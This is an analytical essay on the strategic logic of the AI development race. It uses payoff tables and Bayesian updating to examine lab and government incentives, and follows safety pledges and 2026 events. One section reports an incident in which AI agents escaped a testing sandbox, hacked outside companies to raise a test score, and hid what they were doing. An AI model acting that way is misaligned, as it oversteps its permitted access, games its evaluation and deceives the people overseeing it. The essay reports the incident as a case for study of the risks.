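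Optimists and pessimists about alignment can both cite the behavior of current AI systems. Scribner reports that experts generally agree Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world, but also points to recent cases in which AI agents acted maliciously on their own. An optimist can say that people noticed these failures while the systems were weak enough to correct, and a pessimist can say that developers are failing at the easy stage.

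Good behavior today is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose current models would have a 95% chance of passing their safety tests if today's methods will keep working, and an 80% chance if those methods will fail later. A specialist who initially put the chance of later failure at 30% should lower it only to about 26% when the models pass. A more useful test would be one whose likely result differs sharply between the two cases, such as whether a method developed on one generation of models works on the next without changes.

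Success on alignment can make restraint harder to sustain. If an international effort brought the risk down to Ryan Greenblatt's 7%, an actor in the worked example would gain 3 by building while its rival held back. A pause that began as an assurance game could thus turn into a prisoner's dilemma because it had made AI safer. The parties would need a way to end the pause together before the risk fell that far.

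### Washington and Beijing

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its claim that an American and allied victory is "imperative". The plan also calls for research on control and on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Its stated reason is that developers often can't predict what a model will do, which makes it hard to use AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake. A government could want that research whether it thought the chance of losing control of superintelligence was 1% or 30%.

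It's also unclear what the rivals are racing for. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But according to an article in The Wire China, the Trump administration has so far been more skeptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American AI technology dominant worldwide. More than one country can succeed in a competition for customers, and a country can lose some market share without losing control of its future.

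The plan also predates the latest American position. By October 2026, AI companies were signing on to a voluntary safety pact from President Trump, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman* topic page.

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He said that AI should not be a solo performance by one country, and that China wants it to gallop like a fine horse, with both speed and stability. In these remarks he treats speed and control as compatible, but he doesn't say how likely control is to fail or what China would give up to prevent that.

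*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a prominent 2025 article in The Wire China by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and consider current methods promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and the two researchers saw no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment in it. Official plans focused on getting companies to adopt AI, partly to move the economy away from low-cost exports. Xi's speech a year later similarly emphasized upgrading industry and training for developing countries.

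This evidence covers only what China's government has said and funded in public, so it can't rule out a secret program or Chinese companies with larger ambitions than the government's. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are running it against each other and citing China to justify it.

If they are right, the effect on an American actor depends on its beliefs about alignment. One that puts q at 5% would still build, while one that puts it at 30% would continue only because it fears that someone else will build first. News that China isn't racing therefore matters most to the Americans most worried about losing control, although they would still have to consider their domestic rivals.

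It would be risky to treat China's present course as restraint that an agreement could rely on. Advisers who think AGI is far away have little reason to race for it, whatever they think about alignment. If a breakthrough persuaded them that it was close, the prize would suddenly look large, and they might not yet have formed any view of q. The Wire China article does describe strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risks. It cites a proposed AI security oversight system and a cooperation framework from China's new counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It also notes that the international network of those institutes excludes Chinese institutions.

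### The same estimates with different stakes

The table treats each published figure as if it were q. It keeps the worked example's values for winning and losing and changes only the size of the catastrophe.

| Estimate | Catastrophe 99 times as bad as victory is good | 9 times as bad | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median researcher, general question) | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
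| 10% (low end for Amodei, Musk and Hinton) | Assurance game | On the threshold | Deadlock |
| 20% (high end for Musk and Hinton) | Assurance game | Assurance game | Deadlock |
| 25% (high end for Amodei) | Assurance game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 99.99% (Yampolskiy) | Assurance game | Assurance game | Assurance game |

If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1%, and every estimate in the table is above it. The typical researcher, Musk and Amodei would then have the same basic interest in a joint halt. They could also be much less confident that a rival would hold back. An actor that puts q at exactly 10% must be certain of this when the factor is 9, but only about 7% confident when the factor is 99.

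If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and only Yampolskiy among these people would keep to a halt if breaking it carried no penalties. At 20%, an actor would even prefer a race to a world where nobody builds. For estimates between 5% and 25%, disagreement about the stakes changes the game more than disagreement about the probability.

Public discussion is mostly about the probability. Altman's remark about 10, eight or six is unusual because it hints at the threshold, which is the risk a laboratory head would accept if no rival existed. It would help to know that threshold for each laboratory head.

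### How far do public statements reveal beliefs?

An executive who privately put q at 30% would have reasons to sound calmer in public, since investors, customers and regulators might react badly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about the danger, says many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press. VandeHei and Allen also quote Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Amodei has accused the industry of lying about the risks for too long, according to CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*.

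AI companies also have incentives to sound alarmed. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Sounding worried also helps a lab hire people who care about safety. VandeHei and Allen, who have talked with dozens of people inside these companies, think it would be reckless to dismiss the warnings, but they concede that nobody outside the companies can check them.

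Companies can also raise alarm about the rival instead of the technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the largest technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Ó hÉigeartaigh took part in the research behind that article, so it is not independent support for his view of China. Still, the tactic makes sense in the model. A company that wants to avoid regulation can concede that AI is dangerous, accepting a q of 20%, and argue that China will build it anyway, which lowers the listener's confidence that restraint would work.

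Acts that require personal sacrifice are better evidence of beliefs than words. Suppose that 80% of worried executives would issue a public warning, and that 40% of unworried ones would too, to gain publicity or favorable rules. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that an executive was worried should raise that estimate only to 67% after a warning. If 10% of worried people and 1% of unworried people would resign over safety, a resignation should raise the same estimate to 91%. But Coxon's resignation is evidence of his own beliefs, and he no longer helps decide how fast Anthropic goes. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reports that both men think something terrifying could happen within months. A rival can learn more about Anthropic's likely choices from Amodei's agreement, though he gave up less by expressing it than Coxon did by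 resigning.

Altman said OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, but that decision was costly only if the company would otherwise have sold them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised, which suggests less concern about safety.

Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the leaders giving these warnings are also racing to make AI more powerful. That doesn't prove their warnings insincere, because an actor that expects its rivals to race behaves the same way whether it thinks the risk is high or low.

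If Coxon is right that fear is greater in private, rivals may be underestimating each other's willingness to stop. Suppose two laboratory heads both put q at 20%. In the worked example, each would hold back if at least 36% confident that the other would too. If public statements left each only 25% confident, both would race, even though each had privately concluded that AI was too dangerous to build.

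## Why would a developer who thinks alignment is hard still race?

A developer worried about alignment may race because it distrusts its rivals, but it may also race for the sake of safety. If a less careful rival will build the system anyway, the developer may lower the total risk by building it first.

### Beating a careless rival

The worked example has so far used the same risk for both projects. Suppose instead that A puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it finishes first and 50% if B does, and is certain that B will build its AI regardless of what A does. If A holds back, it has a 50% chance of living under B's aligned AI, worth −4, and a 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe, worth −90. If A races, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30%.

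| | A's risk | B's risk | Total risk | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | – | 50% | 50% | −47 |
| A races, and competition adds no danger | 30% | 50% | 40% | −33.5 |
| A races, and competition adds 20 points to each risk | 50% | 70% | 60% | −52.1 |

If competition adds no danger, racing improves A's payoff by 13.5. A would gain 3.5 of this even if it were as careless as B, because racing gives it a chance to win. The other 10 comes from A being more careful than B.

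If the race leads both developers to cut corners and adds 20 points to each risk, A does better by holding back, even though B is certain to race. In the simpler version of the example, A's entry into the race left the danger unchanged, and racing was always the better reply to a rival that raced.

A's case for racing therefore depends on how much danger the competition creates. A gains by racing as long as competition adds less than about 14.5 points to each risk, but total risk falls only if it adds less than 10. Between those two figures, racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and A still prefers to race because it wants to win. A developer in that position could sincerely believe it was racing for safety, even though it would not race without the prize.

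More generally, joining a race lowers total risk only if

chance of winning × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by competition

A developer with a 10% chance of winning and the same 20-point safety advantage can justify adding only 2 points of risk by racing. How much risk competition adds is unclear from the formal models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a second team can raise the risk from zero to 50% or add none, depending on the enmity between the teams.

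### The saviour premium

In the model by Tan, the loss from catastrophe cancels out only if both projects are equally dangerous. Otherwise, the advantage of deploying first in a winner-takes-all race is

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

As before, V is the value of an aligned AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and D is the loss from catastrophe. Here, π is the state's estimate of each project's chance of alignment. The last term is the saviour premium, the expected loss that a state avoids by keeping a less careful rival from going first.

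The premium grows in proportion to the size of the feared catastrophe, D. If a state puts its own chance of alignment at 70% and its rival's at 50%, the premium is 18 when D is 90 and 180 when D is 900. If deployment costs 10, the state would deploy in either case, even if it expected its AGI to be worthless (V = 0), to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan concludes that the actors most worried about existential risk and their rivals' weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race.

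But general pessimism about alignment doesn't have this effect, because the premium depends on the gap between the two projects. The next table varies the difficulty of alignment in the worked example. It shows what A gains by racing against a rival that is certain to build, and how much added risk would cancel that gain.

| Alignment | A's risk | B's risk | Gain from racing | Added risk that cancels the gain |
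|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 7.4 | 7.9 points |
| Hard, but care helps | 30% | 50% | 13.5 | 14.5 points |
| Nearly impossible | 98% | 99% | 0.6 | 0.6 points |

A developer who thinks alignment is nearly impossible has almost no safety reason to race, since its own victory would be about as deadly as its rival's. The safety case for racing is strongest for a developer who thinks careless developers will probably fail at alignment and careful ones have a real chance.

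The premium also assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If there is instead a probability r that waiting leads to nobody deploying, D is multiplied by (1 − r)(1 − π_rival) − (1 − π_self). This equals zero when r is 40%, using the 70% and 50% figures. If r is 50%, going first adds 4.5 to the expected loss when D is 90 and 45 when D is 900, so a greater fear of catastrophe makes the state more cautious. The most worried developers could therefore race the fastest or show the most restraint, depending on whether they think their rivals might stop.

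### How laboratories justified joining the race

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI launched about six months later. Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind belonged to Google, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

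That fear is about who would control AI, so it lowers L, the payoff when a rival wins with aligned AI, without changing the saviour premium. The fear can justify accepting much more danger. If A valued B's victory at −40 instead of −4, A would race until competition added 30 points to each risk, raising the total risk from 50% to 70%.

Further emails show how quickly a plan to provide an alternative to Google became a plan to outdo everyone. OpenAI (2024) selected and published them to support its side in a lawsuit with Musk, but they are still direct evidence of what its founders thought. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and called for a "high sense of urgency". In July 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that building safe AGI required the best AI results each year and an overwhelming hardware advantage.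 Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested it might be another reason to change course.

Anthropic's founders included people who had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is to do safety research on the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. The company accepted that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but didn't begin releasing Claude until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

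The research argument requires a laboratory to stay near the frontier, but not to lead. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds an argument closer to the saviour premium. It describes the company's work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others.

*Core views* also describes how Anthropic's role would depend on the difficulty of alignment. If alignment is easy, less depends on what the company does. If it is hard but solvable, the company's safety research could make the most difference. If it is essentially unsolvable, the company's task is to gather evidence of that and persuade the world not to build dangerous systems. The table gives almost no reason to race in this last case, and frontier work could still be worthwhile only if the evidence led others to stop. Anthropic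 warned that, until very powerful systems exist, a world where alignment is essentially unsolvable might look like one where it is easy.

Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman both believed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests. Musk, who had once hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, left its board in 2018 and launched xAI in July 2023. He described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023), and hired from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft.

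Each of these laboratories gave the existing ones another competitor. Suppose three developers each carry a 50% risk, and a fourth joins with a 30% risk. If all are equally likely to win, total risk falls from 50% to 45%, provided the newcomer doesn't make anyone hurry. If its arrival adds more than 5 points to every project's risk, the total rises above 50%, even though the newcomer is the most careful of the four.

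### From a promise to a conditional promise

The same reasoning can change a developer's safety commitments after it has joined the race. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

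This is the comparison between −47 and −33.5 in the worked example. It supports continuing if Anthropic's presence adds little to the pressure on everyone else, but not if the payoff from racing is −52.1. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it would still strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

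Some promises in Anthropic's newer policy depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its own models until its protections are at least as good. In an assurance game, this is a sensible way to offer restraint without risking being the only developer to hold back. But it works only if competitors can demonstrate their safety and Anthropic believes the demonstration.

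### Would America do better to race China?

Anthropic's leaders make a similar case about countries. In January 2026, months before he called for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America and its allies should not waste their advantage in computing power.

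An informal simulation posted on LessWrong by its creator tests whether racing China is worth the danger. The creator valued outcomes on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for AI built by a cautious international consortium, and gave each of three outcomes a risk of existential catastrophe and an average value if no catastrophe occurs. The last column is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by that average value.

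| | Risk | Value without catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The US doesn't race and China builds AI | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Racing had an average value of 0.754, slightly higher than the 0.722 for not racing. This result doesn't require great hostility to China. The values for winning and losing a race imply an enmity of only about 0.16 on the scale used by Armstrong and colleagues.

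The result is fragile, however. Racing and not racing would tie if the risk from an unhurried Chinese project were about 11% instead of 15%. One reader thought this risk should be lower than the 10% used in the simulation for a hurried American project, and that change alone would make not racing better.

The same reader objected that the simulation has China build the AI for certain if the United States doesn't race. China's pace might instead depend on how fast the United States goes. The creator agreed that the United States could go more slowly and still have a better than even chance of finishing first. Suppose it won only half the time, and a slower pace cut its risk by 5 percentage points, as the simulation assumes for China. The expected value would be about 0.81, well above the value of racing.

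The creator's own risk estimates were also much higher than those in the simulation, which were meant to suit a typical reader. The creator put the risk at about 60%, mostly from races, and at about 45% without a race. With those risks and the same outcome values, racing is worth about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47. The result reverses because the creator believed racing adds about 15 percentage points of risk, while in the simulation it adds almost none.

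The simulation also includes an attempt to persuade China to join the consortium, which carries a 2% risk. If the attempt fails, China builds AI alone. The attempt is worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. It matches racing at about 13%. Another reader argued that the United States doesn't have to choose, since it could campaign for an agreement and keep racing until China signed. That would be the better policy if racing didn't affect China's willingness to sign.

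### Racing can make the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a developer would not race. A state that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination, and the opponent may also wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that a rival will race can thus become self-fulfilling. They don't say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they don't think any real opponent is certain to.

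In the worked example, if A's choice has no effect on B and competition adds no danger, A must be about 40% confident that B will hold back before A holds back too. That threshold falls to 29% if A's racing would guarantee that B raced too. A then has more to gain from restraint, because racing would remove any chance of B holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state that isn't racing can offer joint safety research, negotiate an agreement with inspections and sanctions, or threaten to sabotage a dangerous project. They are unsure about sabotage, which could lead to war and would probably delay AI only temporarily, since hardware and algorithms would keep improving.

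A 2025 analysis described several signs that states weren't yet racing to build AGI. Governments had invested relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. AI companies are a better example of a self-reinforcing race. Altman wanted to get ahead of Google, and Musk later founded a competitor to OpenAI. Personal quarrels also contributed, since Musk had left OpenAI after its other leaders refused to give him control. Google might have moved just as fast without either of them.

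### Not everyone can be the most careful

Tan notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all justified moving fast by claiming to be safer than the alternative. A developer can help by entering the race even if it isn't the safest, as long as it is safer than the ones it is likely to beat, but developers can't all be safer than average.

Suppose that A and B are equally careful and each project carries a 40% risk. If both knew this, each would need to be only about 12% confident that the other would hold back in order to hold back itself. Now suppose that each thinks its own risk is 30% and the other's is 50%. Each would then need to be about 40% confident. If both are only 25% confident, they race because each believes it is safer than the other. Each then has a true expected payoff of −34.2, compared with 0 if both had held back.

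Developers can easily believe they are more careful than their rivals. They know their own precautions in detail and see much less of their rivals', and people who doubt their company's safety are more likely to leave. The unilateralist's curse adds to the problem, because the developer that most overestimates its own care will be the most eager to go first.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties judge each company's case for safety. If a competitor has a substantially better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay its models until it has. A developer that races because it believes it is more careful than its rivals would have good reason to welcome such comparisons,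 because if it compared badly, its victory might raise the risk.

### A lead has to be spent

Even the most careful developer makes the world safer only if it spends its lead on safety research. Tan's model assumes that each year of this research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Suppose two hurried years of work leave a developer with a 50% risk. It would need about 18 more months of research to reduce that to 30%. If it deployed after half that time, the risk would still be about 39%.

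*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. Given the figures above, that lead could be long enough to make up for the hurry, as long as American developers used most of it for safety work and China didn't catch up by stealing their models.

It is less certain that a developer with a lead would use it to stop. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, many safety methods work only up to some level of capability, so a developer that can't stop there loses much of their benefit. The pressure that led it to race may remain at that level, and investors who paid for the lead may expect it to produce revenue.

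Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But the promise no longer applies if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. A competitor a few weeks behind would therefore release Anthropic from the promise, even if every Chinese laboratory were two years behind. American laboratories would have to stop racing each other before they could use the United States' lead over China for safety.

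## Can accidents or research findings during the race change the game?

An actor's estimate of the danger can change during a race as systems fail in public, researchers publish results, and developers learn from their own tests. A warning shot is an accident or near miss, short of catastrophe, that provides evidence about more capable systems. Many people expect such an event to frighten rivals into slowing down. That depends partly on whether it moves each rival's estimate far enough to cross a threshold.

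### How far one incident moves a belief

Under Bayes' rule, an actor should respond to evidence by multiplying its odds that the race would end in catastrophe by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose an incident is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. An actor that puts q at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. The incident raises those odds to 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The table shows how the same incident changes other starting beliefs, using the thresholds of 3.2% and 10% from the worked example.

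| q before | q after | Game before and after | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | Deadlock, then prisoner's dilemma | 11 |
| 2% | 7.5% | Deadlock, then prisoner's dilemma | 5.4 |
| 5% | 17% | Prisoner's dilemma, then assurance game | 2.1 |
| 30% | 63% | Assurance game both times | Already above 10% |

If A starts at 5% and B at 2%, both still race after the incident, because B rises only to 7.5%, which is below 10%. B would have refused even an enforceable halt before the incident, but it now expects to lose about 4 from the race, so it would accept a halt with penalties. The penalties would have to exceed about 2.5, the amount B could still gain by cheating.

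A second, equally informative incident would raise B to 25% if it were independent of the first. If both came from the same faulty test setup, the second would add little.

Crossing the threshold isn't enough to make A stop, either. At 17%, A must still be about 44% confident that B will hold back.

### Who gets the blame

Rivals can see the same incident and learn different amounts from it. Suppose a developer taking ordinary care would have such an incident 40% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 4. But B thinks this developer was so careless that there was a separate 50% chance of an incident whether or not the danger is real. B then puts the total chance at 70% if the danger is real and 55% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. Someone who started at 5% would move only to 6.3%, and someone who started at 2% would move to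 2.5% and remain in deadlock.

Blaming a rival for an accident can even speed up a race. Suppose A and its rival each began with a 5% risk, and the rival then has an accident. A raises its estimate of the rival's risk to 17% but its estimate of its own risk only to 6.3%. In Tan's winner-takes-all model, this gap of about 11 points creates a saviour premium of about 10 when the loss from catastrophe is 90, which covers the entire cost of deployment in the earlier example. Before the accident, A would have deployed first only if aligned AI were worth at least 10.5. Afterward, A would deploy first even if aligned AI were worth almost nothing, to keep the careless rival from doing so.

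An accident's effect on the race depends on whether people blame one firm or blame haste. If both rivals conclude that haste would have caused the same accident in any laboratory, they should raise their estimates of how much risk racing adds. In the version of the example where holding back means going slower, racing while the other holds back stops being worthwhile once it adds about 2.9 percentage points of risk.

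### When the news is good

Evidence that alignment is easy has the opposite effect. Suppose an actor puts the probability that the danger is real at 30%, well inside the assurance game, and then sees a research result that is four times as likely if the danger isn't real. Its estimate falls to 9.7%, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. It is barely inside, since it could gain only 0.3 by building while its rival held back.

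The absence of incidents is evidence too. The developer in the example has a 60% chance of getting through a year without an incident if the danger is real, and a 90% chance if it isn't. If a warning shot had raised an actor's estimate of the chance that the danger is real to 17%, one quiet year would lower it to 12% and a second to 8.6%. An actor can therefore reasonably become less worried after a warning shot without forgetting it. Quiet years would be weaker evidence if both sides were holding back, because nobody would be building the systems most likely to fail, or if developers were hiding their failures, which a developer eager to keep racing has a motive to do.

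Some advances in alignment research would encourage rivals to slow down. For example, a method that reliably aligns a system but takes a year to apply wouldn't help a rushed project, so two rivals choosing between fast and slow development would have a stronger reason to go slowly. But if they were deciding whether to build the system at all, the same method might lead them to build it.

### Tan's case against warning shots

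Tan doubts that a "Chernobyl moment" would slow the race. His examples are a trading agent that sets off a global financial collapse and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. Such an event might persuade both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in his model the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy, and the winner's prize wouldn't change. Greater fear would even make both sides hurry if each thinks its own project is the safer one.

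His abstract states flatly that warning shots will fail, but the body of the paper makes an exception for any severe enough to lead to either penalties for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize.

The threshold argument gives a different answer because it treats a warning shot mainly as evidence about probability. In Tan's notation, the incident that raises q from 5% to 17% lowers π, the chance of alignment, from 95% to 83%. With a deployment cost of 10, a catastrophic loss of 90 and no prize for second place, his two thresholds change as follows:

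| Value of aligned AI at which a state deploys | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| If its rival would otherwise deploy | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| If its rival would wait | 15.3 | 31.1 |

Suppose aligned AI is worth 20. Before the incident, a state deploys no matter what its rival does. Afterward, it still deploys if it is certain that its rival is about to, as Tan expects, but it prefers to wait if its rival would also wait. It will wait only if it thinks there is at least about a 42% chance that nobody will deploy if it does.

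A warning shot can change the game without changing what anyone does. To stop the race without penalties, it must also change what each side expects the other to do. A public accident might do this, because each side knows that the other saw it, but a near miss that a laboratory keeps secret cannot.

### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are the closest thing yet to a test of this question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the alarm to a series of disclosures by AI labs. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

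The debate changed on July 21, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds that they organized themselves and concealed what they were doing. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

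The incident harmed nobody and cost little, so it matters for what it implies about stronger systems. A pessimist can argue that agents willing to attack strangers for a test score would do far worse things if they were more capable. An optimist can answer that the main failure was a leaky test environment, which engineers know how to fix.

Rivals could also blame OpenAI for the incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A rival that believed this could reasonably treat the incident as evidence about OpenAI in particular, and move its own estimate by about one point instead of twelve.

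### From an open letter to a call for pacing

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They also acknowledged that competition was too intense for any laboratory to slow down alone.

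The letter asked for less than its title suggests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a means of slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI supported the letter as a company but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi). Someone who put q at 2% could have signed, because the ability to slow down is worth having if alarming evidence might arrive later. The signatures therefore don't show that 1,324 people had crossed the threshold.

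Dario Amodei went further on September 12, calling for slowing down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI incident, which suggested to him what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

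He says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and argues that every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it. In Bayesian terms, he is asking his competitors to use the ratio of 4 instead of 1.3. His admission about Anthropic helps his case, because carelessness at a second lab makes it harder to blame the first incident on OpenAI's own failings.

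Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
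3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

This sequence fits an assurance game, in which rivals need to see each other's restraint before relying on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, embedded evaluators also make that restraint visible.

Amodei also says he did not support slowing down in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models provide plenty of evidence, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His position changed partly because he now thinks extra time would be more useful.

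VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Altman agreed within hours and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction of the proposal. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but he describes each as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, which is closer to an assurance game.

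### Washington and Beijing reply

Neither government treated the warnings as a reason to stop. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that China's foreign ministry responded a day later by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

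Trump's remark is close to what Tan would predict. It is about the prize for winning, which the incident had not changed. We can't tell from it how likely Trump thinks catastrophe is. A leader whose estimate quadrupled from 1% to 4% after the summer's events would still want to race.

Beijing was objecting to Amodei's plan to keep China behind, not to his concerns about safety. He had called for cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. China's leaders could reject that plan and still accept everything he said about losing control of AI. Castillo and Chan also note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

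After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds it in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline doesn't restrain either government, but it could make both more likely to learn of the next accident.

At home, Trump chose to let AI companies regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and that Trump described it as "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws but contains no penalty, so a company that wanted to race before signing had the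 same incentive to race afterward.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation had largely stalled, though it might revive once Democrats take control of Congress.

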